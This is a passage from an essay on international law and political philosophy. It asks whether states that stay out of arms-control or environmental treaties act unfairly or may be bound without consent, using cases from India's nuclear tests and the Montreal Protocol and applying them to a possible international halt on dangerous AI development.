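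| Stop producing fissile material and help negotiate a ban | Both still produce it. Talks on a ban opened in Geneva in August 1998 but lapsed within weeks, and Pakistan has blocked them since 2009. |
| Stop developing nuclear weapons and do not deploy them | India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170. |
| Stop developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Both have built longer-range missiles and are working on missiles that carry several warheads. |
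| Do not export weapons technology | Khan's network supplied Libya until 2003. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004 and India a stricter one in 2005. |
| Resume dialogue and avoid provocations | The prime ministers met in Lahore in February 1999, but the two countries fought in Kashmir that summer and again clashed in May 2025. |

The warhead figures are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2026. The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that India's total rose by about ten in a year while Pakistan's was stable. The institute also thinks that India may have begun to deploy about twelve warheads on a submarine in peacetime. It had long assumed that India stored its warheads apart from its launchers, so this would be a further step away from what the Council asked for. Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge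 over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026) reports that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles in the May 2025 fighting, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

### Did the pressure fail?

The table gives critics a good case. Neither country complied with the Council's requests that mattered most to its security. Ten years after the tests, a waiver gave India access to nuclear trade that NPT members had secured by giving up the bomb. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed it as the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". A government thinking of staying outside a future treaty could conclude that penalties don't last long and that suppliers eventually agree to trade.

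That lesson holds only for some states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in the same month as India but received no exemption. India had a large market, a better record on nuclear exports and, in the American view, value as a counterweight to China. India is still at a disadvantage outside the NPT, because China has blocked its application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that members should belong to the treaty.

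The dates make it hard to credit pressure with India's lasting halt to testing. The Embassy of India's *Statements on UN Security Council reaction to Pakistan nuclear tests* (1998) records that the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, confirmed a voluntary moratorium to parliament on 27 May, ten days before resolution 1172. American sanctions on India had been in force for two weeks by then, but the government had probably planned to stop once it had its data. Pressure better explains Pakistan's moratorium, which Pakistan announced on 11 June, five days after the resolution, when its IMF money was at risk.

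The case that pressure kept the halt in place is stronger. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to run the 1998 tests, said publicly that India's hydrogen bomb had performed below its design and that the country needed to test again. The government rejected his account and did not test. It had a strategic reason for caution, since a new Indian test would invite a Pakistani one, but by then it also stood to lose uranium imports and foreign reactor deals. Other countries' restraint helped as well. North Korea is the only state known to have tested since May 1998. In late 2025 President Trump claimed, without giving evidence, that Pakistan was testing secretly, which Pakistan denied.

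Resolution 1172 had less to do with the improvement in export controls than later events did. India passed its 2005 law in response to resolution 1540, and the prospect of nuclear trade with the United States gave it a reason to adopt the suppliers' lists. Pakistan acted after Khan's network was exposed. Both governments accepted rules that did not limit their own arsenals.

Only some of India's promises became legally binding. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA is a treaty, so India has consented to a legal duty to allow inspection of the civilian facilities it listed. The status of its test moratorium is less certain. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, so a unilateral promise can create an obligation if the state means it to. But Vajpayee told parliament on 8 June 1998 that India was willing to explore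 turning its moratorium into a "de jure obligation", which implies that it was not one yet. In February 1999, India and Pakistan each undertook to keep their moratoriums unless extraordinary events jeopardised their supreme interests, a condition close to the NPT's withdrawal clause. India is therefore probably still legally free to test, but a test would end its American waiver and put its other nuclear imports at risk.

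## Is it unfair to stay out of rules that others keep for everyone's benefit?

India says the NPT treats it unfairly. States that gave up the bomb can reply that India is being unfair to them, because it benefits from a world with few nuclear-armed states while refusing the limits that keep the number low. This is a version of the fair-play argument, which claims that whoever benefits from a cooperative scheme owes a share of its burdens. A non-party that ignores this moral duty breaks no international law, but it may give other states a good reason to pressure it. The argument is strongest against a state that benefits from other states' efforts. But if a state developed uncontrollable AI while others held back, the more serious complaint would be that it was endangering them.

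### Hart and Rawls

In 1955, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". The American philosopher John Rawls adopted this principle in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), the principle covers practices that are reasonably just and benefit everyone involved. People owe the duty to those whose cooperation produces the benefit, so a free rider wrongs them even if its shirking does not threaten the scheme.

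Suppose the states around a lake agree to limit their catches, and the fish recover. One state never joined, and its few boats now catch more than before. It has broken no promise and has barely affected the stock. Under Hart's principle, the others can still complain, because their restraint made its larger catch possible.

Hart gives the right to demand compliance to those who have accepted the restrictions themselves. Japan could have built nuclear weapons but joined the NPT, so it is in a good position to accuse India of free riding. The accusation is much weaker from the United States or Russia, which kept their arsenals. India can reply that Japan gave up the option under American protection, while India sought a similar guarantee in the 1960s and did not get one.

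### Does receiving a benefit create a debt?

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, attacked the principle of fairness in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* retells his example, in which some neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people one day a year to play records, read news and tell stories over it. After 138 days your turn comes. You have sometimes enjoyed the programmes, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thought you clearly had no duty to give up your day, because otherwise people could put you in their debt just by benefiting you. If the principle held for states, a dozen rich ones could launch a space telescope, publish its pictures and charge every other government for them.

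Defenders of fair play mostly agree with Nozick that you don't owe your neighbours a day's work, but they deny that the principle implies you do. Some say a passive listener is not a participant in the scheme. Others say the entertainment is worth too little to create a duty.

A. John Simmons objected in 1979 that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. Police protection and national defence reach everyone in a country, and nobody can meaningfully refuse them. Simmons allowed that a person might still incur a duty by enjoying such a benefit, if she thought it worth the price and knew that a cooperative scheme provided it. He doubted that many citizens meet this test, since most think they buy public services from the government with their taxes. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* concludes that a version of fair play requiring acceptance has limited use for justifying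 political duties, because people can't meaningfully refuse the state's most important benefits.

George Klosko, the principle's leading defender, dropped the requirement of acceptance. He argues that a scheme can create obligations for people who never chose its benefits if it meets three conditions. The benefits must be worth the effort of providing them. They must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning indispensable for a satisfactory life. And the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. The neighbours' broadcasts fail the second condition, while protection from invasion meets it.

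Simmons replied that Klosko had stopped arguing from fairness and was relying on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods. If the duty comes from how much people need the good, the states already contributing to it have no special claim against one that doesn't. Klosko's version still fits shared dangers better than Simmons's, because no government can decline a stable climate or an intact ozone layer. It also requires the terms to be fair, so a state that stays out can argue that they aren't.

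### Do states accept the benefits of international law?

Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, applies the argument to governments and keeps Simmons's requirement of acceptance. He claims that states can accept the benefits of international law, and that many existing states therefore have a moral duty to obey it. He also argues that Simmons's objections to a duty to obey domestic law do not carry over to relations between states. They might not because there are fewer than 200 states, most of them employ lawyers who know which rules protect them, and no world government protects them in return for taxes.

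But Lefkowitz's argument is about obeying international law, which leaves a state free to decline a treaty. A holdout that keeps to custom and to the treaties it has joined could say that it is doing its share. The argument would have to treat a treaty as a separate scheme to show that the holdout also owes something to that treaty's members. If the members of an AI treaty shared safety tests and incident reports, a non-party that used them would have accepted a benefit. The members' restraint would protect the non-party whether it wanted that or not, so the argument would have to rely on Klosko's conditions for that benefit.

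### Ten states and a shared good

Restraint that protects everyone is a public good. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, Whiteside (2009) explains that one person's use of a public good leaves just as much for others, and that people normally can't stop others from enjoying it. He gives the example of a lighthouse, which guides every ship that passes.

Suppose each of ten states can pay 4 to contribute to a public good, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 1. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 and pays 4, so it nets 6. If one stays out, it receives 9 and pays nothing, while the others each net 5. Whatever the others do, a state pays 4 to contribute and gets back only 1 from its own contribution, so it does better by staying out. If all ten stay out, they all get nothing. The fair-play complaint fits this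 case exactly, because the holdout gains its extra 3 from a scheme the others pay for.

Suppose instead that every state gains 10 if all ten comply, and none gains anything otherwise. Complying still costs 4. A lone holdout then gets 0 instead of 6, and each of the others loses 4.

| | Each contribution helps everyone a little | The good requires all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All ten contribute | 6 each | 6 each |
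| One stays out | Holdout 9, others 5 | Holdout 0, others −4 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 each | 0 each |

The holdout in the right-hand column has no benefit to enjoy, so it is not free riding. The charge against it is that it has destroyed something the others needed or exposed them to danger. Neither Nozick's objection nor Simmons's applies to this charge, since a state can owe it to others not to endanger them even if it has received nothing from them.

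The two cases also need different remedies. A state is tempted to stay out when each contribution helps a little, even if it trusts everyone else. When the good requires all ten states to contribute, a state that trusts the others has good reason to comply, so the problem is trust. If a government thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all nine comply is only about 39 per cent, and the expected value of complying is slightly below zero.

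### Which case does a halt on dangerous AI resemble?

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. One state or a few can supply a "single best effort", such as deflecting an asteroid. "Aggregate efforts", such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on what all states do together. "Weakest links" depend on the states that contribute least. Smallpox survived until the last country stopped its spread. Barrett has separate categories for mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do, and for coordination on common standards.

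A halt on dangerous AI is a form of mutual restraint, but its benefits could fit either column of the table. If the worry is that more AI development means more cyberattacks and accidents, each state that stops reduces the harm a little, as with emissions. If the worry is a system that escapes control and threatens everyone, a single holdout could be enough to cause disaster, as with smallpox. In that case, a country without the chips or engineers to build such a system can stay outside the treaty without weakening it, at least until the technology gets cheaper or a developer moves there.

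The comparison with smallpox fails because no government gains from keeping smallpox circulating, whereas a holdout may expect to gain a great deal from advanced AI. Suppose the halt is worth 6 to each state, and a state that goes ahead alone gains 20 if its system stays under control but loses 50 if it doesn't. Going ahead has the higher expected value whenever the state puts the chance of losing control below 20 per cent. At 5 per cent it expects to gain 16.5, and at 30 per cent it expects to lose 1. So two governments with the same interests can disagree about whether to stop simply because they estimate the risk differently.

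In this invented example, the holdout's choice is wrong even if its optimism is justified, because the holdout imposes a larger expected loss on others than the gain it keeps. If each of the other nine states would also lose 50 from a loss of control, a 5 per cent chance of one gives each an expected loss of 2.5, or 22.5 together. The holdout expects to gain 10.5 more than it would under the halt.

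### Does a holdout profit from its rivals' restraint?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up, which is the main fear of governments that oppose a unilateral pause. But catching up takes twelve months rather than six, because about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. A holdout that trails the leaders would thus gain ground when they stop, but lose much of the research it had been copying.

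In Gan's model, both countries gain if they both pause, although each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement lasts only while each can detect cheating and respond in time. The time they have to do so shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep accumulating chips that a cheater could use to move faster. In his main example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact durations.

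Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control as a harm to both countries that can outweigh the prize for winning. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the countries think catastrophe would be harmful enough, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. If they think it less harmful, and especially when the two are almost level, both race. Two cases fall in between. In "Trust", both want a mutual pause but fear being the only one to stop, much like the ten states that must all comply. In "Subversion", the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

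In subversion, a holdout profits from others' restraint. This can happen even when the two countries agree about the danger, since the model assumes a loss of control would be equally bad for both. The leader is likely to win even if it pauses, so it will pause at a lower level of danger than the other country. The smaller the advantage from winning, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It nevertheless concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also links stability to the danger, arguing that the more an agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe, the more security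 a state gives up by abandoning it.

### Terms that are unfair to late developers

A state that stays out may accept the principle of fair play and still object to its share. States that industrialised early emitted greenhouse gases freely for more than a century, and the five nuclear powers tested their bombs before the NPT's cut-off date. A halt on AI would leave the United States and China with the most capable existing models, while other countries would have to give up the chance of catching up. Klosko's third condition supports this objection. The philosopher Calvin Normore makes the related objection that fair play is a conservative principle, because it requires people to support the existing scheme even if a different one would have served them better.

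In the ten-state example, suppose that contributing costs two late developers 9 instead of 4. If all ten contribute, those two net only 1 each, while the other eight net 6 each. Everyone is still better off than with no scheme, but the division is lopsided. If each of the eight pays 1 into a fund for the other two, all ten states net 5. The eight still do better than the 4 they would each net by contributing without the other two. A late developer could no longer call the terms unfair, though it would still be tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' contributions for nothing.

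Negotiators of the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* faced this problem. The treaty's preamble mentions the needs of developing countries, and its terms gave those with low consumption of these substances ten extra years to meet the limits. India and China, which wanted money and technology as well, stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

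Unfair terms are a good reason to refuse to contribute to a scheme, but a much weaker reason to endanger people. A late developer that received a bad offer on AI could fairly refuse to fund inspections or share its research, and it could press for better terms. It could not justify running a system that it had strong reason to think uncontrollable, just as excessive taxes would not justify a factory owner in poisoning a river.

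### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol also gave its members a way to make staying out less profitable. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to ban imports of Annex A chemicals from non-parties starting on 1 January 1990, and exports to non-parties starting on 1 January 1993. These chemicals are the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and the halons used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 wording, which UNEP also publishes, applied the export ban only to developing-country members. Later amendments extended the bans to other chemicals.

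A ban on the chemicals alone would have been easy to get round, because a non-party could have put them in refrigerators and sold those. Under Article 4, the parties therefore had to list products containing Annex A chemicals and ban imports of them from non-parties. They also had to study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded that this was not feasible. The parties agreed to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making and using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting equipment that would help non-parties produce them. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

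Like the Antarctic rules on toothfish imports, these limits bind only the parties, but they reduce what a state can gain by staying out. A non-party could keep making CFCs, but its market shrank as more countries joined. Non-parties that made no CFCs found them harder to buy.

Paragraph 8 matters most for fairness because it lets parties trade normally with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-party fully complies with the limits and has supplied the data to show it. A state can therefore avoid the trade penalty without signing. Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the protocol but not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so members cannot accept only the easy limits and escape the trade rules on the rest.

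By 2009 every UN member had joined. It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed. The usual example of a country they persuaded is South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992. But countries also had other reasons to join, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, the fund for developing countries and substitutes that made compliance cheaper. Supporters of such limits have tried to get them into other treaties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning imports of plastics and their raw materials from non-parties.

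### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked whether trade penalties could do the same for the climate. He began with the free-riding problem. In his simple model of ten equal countries, carbon prices and emission cuts reach only 10 per cent of the efficient level when each country acts alone. Voluntary agreements barely help, because only groups of two or three countries are stable. Each new member raises the carbon price the group should charge, which makes leaving more tempting.

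Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each maintain a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to taxing the carbon in each import, because most emissions come from activities outside international trade. The United States, for example, exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

He then simulated 15 countries and regions choosing whether to join, for four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. With no tariff, nobody joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even at the highest tariff. Many preferred facing the tariff to making such costly cuts, and because the club was then smaller, its tariffs hurt outsiders less.

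Nordhaus estimated that if the other rich countries had joined at $25 a ton, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside with no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with a 4 per cent tariff. With a 2 per cent tariff, he estimated that staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, while its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to others. It is hard to call that penalty extortion when it is smaller than the harm, though he found that how closely the two matched varied between regions.

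The burden would fall unevenly. In the simulations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases and the European Union in 83, but India joined in only 53 and South Africa in 45. South Africa's economy is carbon-intensive, so it must either make expensive cuts or suffer heavy trade losses. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until they reached middle incomes. This partly answers the late-developer objection but does not resolve South Africa's.

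The results also assume that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus recognised that his tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and wanted governments to amend it to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He warned that the method "should not be used for every worthy initiative". Governments have not tried his version. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2023 has no penalty tariffs.

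For AI, the $100 result is the most relevant, because penalties work only if they exceed what a state expects to gain by staying out. A government that wanted AI mainly for commercial growth might join to avoid losing its export markets, but one that expected a decisive military advantage would probably readily accept a tariff of a few per cent. The United States and China could also retaliate. In April 2025 each raised its tariffs on the other above 100 per cent, and neither had given up its ambitions in AI when they agreed on a truce the following month.

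## When is it legitimate to bind a state without its consent?

A tariff on non-parties makes staying out of a treaty expensive but still possible. Declaring a state bound by a rule it has refused goes further, and legal authority alone does not make it right. Most writers accept that it can be right when a refusal gravely endangers other people and the refusing state had a fair say in the rule. They disagree about how much a refusal should count and who may judge it.

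### What consent protects

Because each state must accept a treaty separately, Tonga's refusal has the same legal effect as China's. Besson (2016) argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* that this helps weak states resist powerful ones and protects their citizens' equal voice in making the law. Pavel adds that consent stops outsiders from imposing a rule on a country for its own good. In her view, a state's independence matters only because it lets citizens govern themselves and protects their rights.

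On that view, a refusal deserves less respect when a government is not acting for its people. As president, Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began examining his campaign against drugs, in which police and others had killed thousands of people without trial. The withdrawal was lawful, but it mainly served Duterte. The Court kept jurisdiction over the years when the Philippines was a member, and Philippine police arrested him on its warrant in March 2025.

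Governments often accept rules under pressure. Pavel reports that the United States threatened Brazil and India with reduced access to its market unless they accepted the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. It also threatened to cut aid to countries that would not agree to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court. Treaty law treats consent given under economic pressure as valid, so a signature does not show that the terms were fair.

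The third objection is that requiring consent lets any state refuse to take part, which can defeat a scheme that needs every state. The American legal scholar Andrew Guzman made this objection in a 2012 article, *Against Consent*, arguing that a consent requirement favours the status quo because a state that would lose a little can block or weaken a rule that would greatly benefit the rest.

Pavel thinks the deeper problem is that unlimited freedom to refuse makes every state less secure. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who argued that without shared rules people disagree about what their rights are, the strong impose their own reading, and nobody can be sure that others will reciprocate. In 1994 Canada excluded certain fishing disputes from the ICJ's jurisdiction, two days before it passed a law allowing its officers to board foreign vessels in international waters. When Canada seized a Spanish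 trawler the next year, Spain sued, but the Court held that it could not hear the case because of Canada's exclusion.

Pavel's argument shows that some rules, such as those on borders and non-interference, must bind every state. It gives weaker support for binding every state to any particular rule on climate or technology, because states can be secure in their independence while disagreeing about how much carbon to emit.

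### Weil's warning

The best-known attack on binding states against their will is *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), by the French international lawyer Prosper Weil. He worried about peremptory norms, duties owed to all states, and the growing idea that general custom binds everyone. All three make a rule's force depend partly on how important its subject is.

*In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas, 1996) reconstructs Weil's argument for requiring consent. International law exists so that states with different religions, ideologies and degrees of power can coexist and cooperate. Weil thought it could do this only if it stayed neutral between their values and relied on rules they had accepted. On this view, if lawyers may argue from the importance of a value, nobody can tell in advance which rules exist. For example, it is unclear how many ratifications are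 enough, or whether states that signed but never ratified count. Powerful governments can exploit the uncertainty, and whichever group dominates international meetings can present its own values as those of humanity. Weil feared "domination of the minority by the majority", and he called the persistent objector rule the "acid test" of whether custom rests on the will of states.

The American scholar Richard Falk dismissed Weil's article as nostalgia. Tasioulas takes it more seriously but objects that Weil assumed, without showing it, that the older law of consent had secured peace and cooperation, and that the world had not changed in ways that called for a different law. The first half of the twentieth century makes the first assumption hard to defend. The law has also moved away from Weil's position. Alvarez, in *The Relativity Apocalypse Is Nigh*, remarks that few people now dispute peremptory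 norms or obligations *erga omnes*.

Weil's fear had some basis, though. The Inter-American Court's 2025 climate opinion relied more on a norm's necessity than on evidence that states had accepted it. But a legal system that adopted his remedy and exempted every determined objector would have exempted apartheid South Africa.

### Community interest

Weil's opponents deny that the law should treat each state as if it existed separately before the law began. In *Obligations arising for states without or against their will*, a republication of lectures from 1993, the German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat (2008) accepts that states' will plays a large part in creating their obligations but denies that it can explain all of them. He argues that states belong to a community with a small number of basic rules that bind them as members. A government that relies on its neighbours' duty not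 to invade it cannot treat its own duty not to invade them as optional.

Tomuschat (2019) notes that early international lawyers gave no thought to preserving the natural foundations of life on Earth, which seemed to exist in "eternal harmony", and that the law of state responsibility dealt mainly with disputes between two states. Consent works well for a dispute over a river boundary, because the two states that agree on the line are the ones that live with it, but it works badly for the atmosphere, where people everywhere suffer the effects of agreements their governments may not have made.

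In lectures given in 1994, Bruno Simma, another German lawyer and later an ICJ judge, defined community interest as a consensus among states that respect for certain basic values should not be left to each state's discretion. This answers part of Weil's objection, because it requires a consensus among governments, which a good moral argument cannot replace. In 2010, the ICJ reasoned that Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful because nothing prohibited it. Simma criticised the Court for relying on the *Lotus* approach, which he called an "old, tired view of international law".

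However, governments can agree that a value matters without agreeing on what it requires. Nearly all of them accept that the climate concerns everyone, yet they have argued for thirty years about who should cut emissions and by how much. The argument from community interest is a good reason to make a state answer to others on such a subject, but a much weaker reason to bind it to one particular scheme.

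### Lawmaking that already goes round consent

The American scholar Laurence Helfer asked in 2008 when binding unwilling states helps. Rules that need consent suffer from a participation deficit, because states whose conduct matters stay out. Imposing a rule brings those states in but may create a compliance deficit, because governments tend to ignore duties they never accepted. Helfer argued that this trade-off disappears for problems where each state does better by complying once the rule exists. Where states are still tempted to cheat, an imposed rule formally binds more of them without changing how they act.

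India's compliance with resolution 1540 fits the first group, because India had its own reasons to keep nuclear material from terrorists. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from breaking a rule would fit the second group.

Majority voting is one way to make rules without each state's agreement, and both Guzman and Pavel want more of it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and other countries, and the new limits bind even the parties that voted against them. Pavel's other example, the International Whaling Commission, is weaker because a government that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and resumed hunting in 1993. In both cases, a vote binds only states that chose to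 join, so this kind of majority voting relies on consent given in advance.

In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Nico Krisch studied competition law, terrorist financing and climate change. He found that treaty-making still depended heavily on consent, and that powerful states often bypassed it by acting alone or in small groups. For example, the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. In 2000, when it had 29 members, the task force listed fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Nauru, Panama and the Philippines, and advised banks to be careful with them. These countries and territories had not voted on the standards, but by 2006 all of them had changed their rules enough to come off the list.

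Such pressure doesn't always succeed. From 2012 the European Union required foreign airlines to pay for the emissions of their whole flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, the United States passed a law allowing its government to do the same, and the EU suspended the scheme for intercontinental flights within a year.

Besson correctly objects that most of this happens outside the formal sources of international law, so it does not show that the law itself has abandoned consent. But if governments avoid treaties because any state can refuse them, and instead make rules in clubs that small states cannot enter, a strict consent requirement no longer gives those states the protection that justifies it.

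### Standards that do not rely on consent alone

In a 2006 article, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for the legitimacy of global institutions such as the World Trade Organization. They thought the consent of states was too weak a standard, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often cannot realistically refuse. Their test still requires the continuing consent of democratic states. An institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed. Its conduct must match its declared aims and procedures. It must publish enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge its goals.

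Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher of democracy, gives consent a larger role. No world parliament is accountable to the world's people, so states remain the best means of holding large powers to account, and their consent connects international law to their citizens. But he thinks some aims are morally mandatory, including preventing a climate catastrophe and keeping the peace. A state may reject a particular treaty that it reasonably thinks unfair or ineffective, but it may not simply decline to help with the problem, and it owes other states an acceptable explanation for its refusal. If it has none, they may be justified in putting pressure on it.

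Besson argues that international law has authority because it helps states act together when they reasonably disagree about what to do. She treats consent as an exception to that authority, not its source. When a democratic state refuses a rule, the rule may still be legally valid for that state, but the state has no moral duty to obey it. Only democracies can use the exception, because its purpose is to give their citizens an equal voice. Even they cannot use it against basic political equality or absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Their consent must also be free, fair and informed.

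Besson rejects some critics' view that consent should be excluded altogether where the world needs common action. She argues that states already have a duty to coordinate on such problems, so a state that refuses is departing from that duty. She also thinks people can design democratic institutions to look beyond self-interest.

Under Besson's account, India could rely on its refusal to join the NPT because it is a democracy, while North Korea could not, whatever the legal effect of its withdrawal. The law on treaties treats the two states alike. Besson's result is odd for people living downwind, because an election gives a government authority over its voters, and foreigners exposed to the fallout had no vote. The democratic argument for requiring consent is therefore strong for rules about a country's own affairs but weak for rules about conduct that mainly endangers people elsewhere.

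Besson claims that, in practice, international law never imposes obligations without consent. That is also hard to reconcile with resolution 1540, unless joining the UN counts as consent to whatever the Security Council later decides.

### When refusing is itself wrong

The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that believers in consent should disregard some wrongful refusals, just as they already disregard a "yes" given at gunpoint. In his example, a flight attendant trying to save the injured after a plane crash orders a passenger to do as she says, and the passenger replies that he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and therefore leaves the passenger with the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

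Suppose one country has an unsafe dam above a valley in another. The downstream country and its neighbours offer a treaty under which independent engineers would inspect the dam and could order the reservoir lowered. The countries offering the treaty would pay for the lost electricity. The upstream government refuses because it wants to keep generating at full capacity. If the dam may collapse and the terms are fair, the refusal is wrong. On Estlund's principle, the engineers' orders then bind the upstream state morally as though it had joined.

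Normative consent would add to the upstream state's existing duty not to drown its neighbours, though a critic can argue that the duty is enough. The duty does not specify whether the water should fall by five metres or ten, or who should measure it. Normative consent would give those decisions to the engineers, which makes it useful for shared dangers, where states often accept the aim but refuse inspection.

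Small changes to the example defeat the argument. If the downstream country chose all the engineers and had long wanted to survey its rival's defences, refusing them would be reasonable. The upstream state would still have to make the dam safe, but not under the engineers' orders. If the two governments' experts honestly disagreed about whether the dam was sound, the parties could not tell whether the refusal was wrong until somebody settled the facts, and Estlund's principle does not specify who should do that. The same problem would arise with AI, since experts dispute the size of the danger.

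Estlund's principle concerns authority, the power to give orders that create duties. It does not by itself permit enforcement, such as crossing the border to open the dam's gates. Wrongly refusing to lend your car to a neighbour who needs to reach a hospital may be shameful, but it does not mean that you lent the car. Likewise, the principle does not change a non-party's legal position.

### Conditions for binding a state that refuses

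These authors start from different theories, but their requirements overlap a good deal. Five conditions recur, although no author combines them in quite this way.

- **Grave harm to others.** Pavel answers the charge of paternalism by pointing out that a rule against harming other people is not paternalistic. Christiano limits the right to refuse only for urgent common aims. Besson would also protect the basic rights of a state's own citizens, so harm abroad is not the only ground that these writers accept.
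- **A fair chance to take part.** Pavel rejects rules that one state or a small group imposes, and Besson asks for equal rights to participate and vote. Resolution 1540 did badly by this standard, because the five permanent members settled a draft before the others saw it. Taking part does not require a veto, so a state that argued its case and lost has been heard. Besson and Marti, in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation*, would go beyond governments with a model of multiple representation.
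- **Fair burdens.** Christiano allows a state to reject an unfair scheme, and it is not wrong, in Estlund's sense, to refuse exploitative terms. The ozone fund for developing countries shows how negotiators can repair this defect.
- **Review.** Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution and revise its aims, and Pavel wants impartial courts. In 2001 the Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom it suspected of financing terrorism, and he had no way to contest the evidence. The European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze in 2008. The Council created the office of an ombudsperson the next year to examine such complaints, and took Kadi off its list in 2012.
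- **The least intrusive means.** Support for this is more indirect. Pavel would keep consent for local matters such as shared rivers, and Besson wants international courts to leave democracies room in applying human rights. Applied to a dangerous factory, the condition would favour a duty to report leaks over foreign inspection, and inspection over an order to close, as long as the milder measure was enough.

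Weil would have accepted little of this, because each condition requires a judgment about harm or fairness, and he wanted to determine what the law is without such judgments.

### Who decides that the conditions are met?

If a government that refuses a rule also decides whether the rule can legitimately bind it, it judges its own case, but the states that want to bind it are no more impartial. This is Kant's problem of the strong imposing their own view of everyone's rights. The European airline scheme had a good purpose, but Europe alone set its terms and judged them fair.

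The Security Council already has legal power over nearly every state, and Pavel thinks its record disqualifies it as an impartial judge. The Council has referred Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court, for instance, but never one of its permanent members, which can veto any such referral.

She would let a majority or supermajority of states decide certain matters, including climate change, the global commons, the use of force and the worst abuses of human rights. Courts with compulsory jurisdiction would protect each state's basic rights, so that the majority did not replace the powerful as the oppressor. However, if each state had one vote, two thirds of the UN's members could represent only about 8 per cent of the world's population. Weighting votes by population would let India and China together block a two-thirds majority. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is a better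 model because it requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

Besson would discount the refusals of undemocratic governments, and Buchanan and Keohane rely on the consent of democratic ones. Both approaches would need someone to certify which states are democracies, and governments with an interest in the answer would probably do the certifying. Pavel prefers to give every state the same basic protections, whatever its government, because people living under a dictatorship may later govern themselves and will need an independent state to do so.

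A court is the most impartial candidate, but the ICJ cannot judge a holdout state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. It can issue advisory opinions without that acceptance, but they are not binding.

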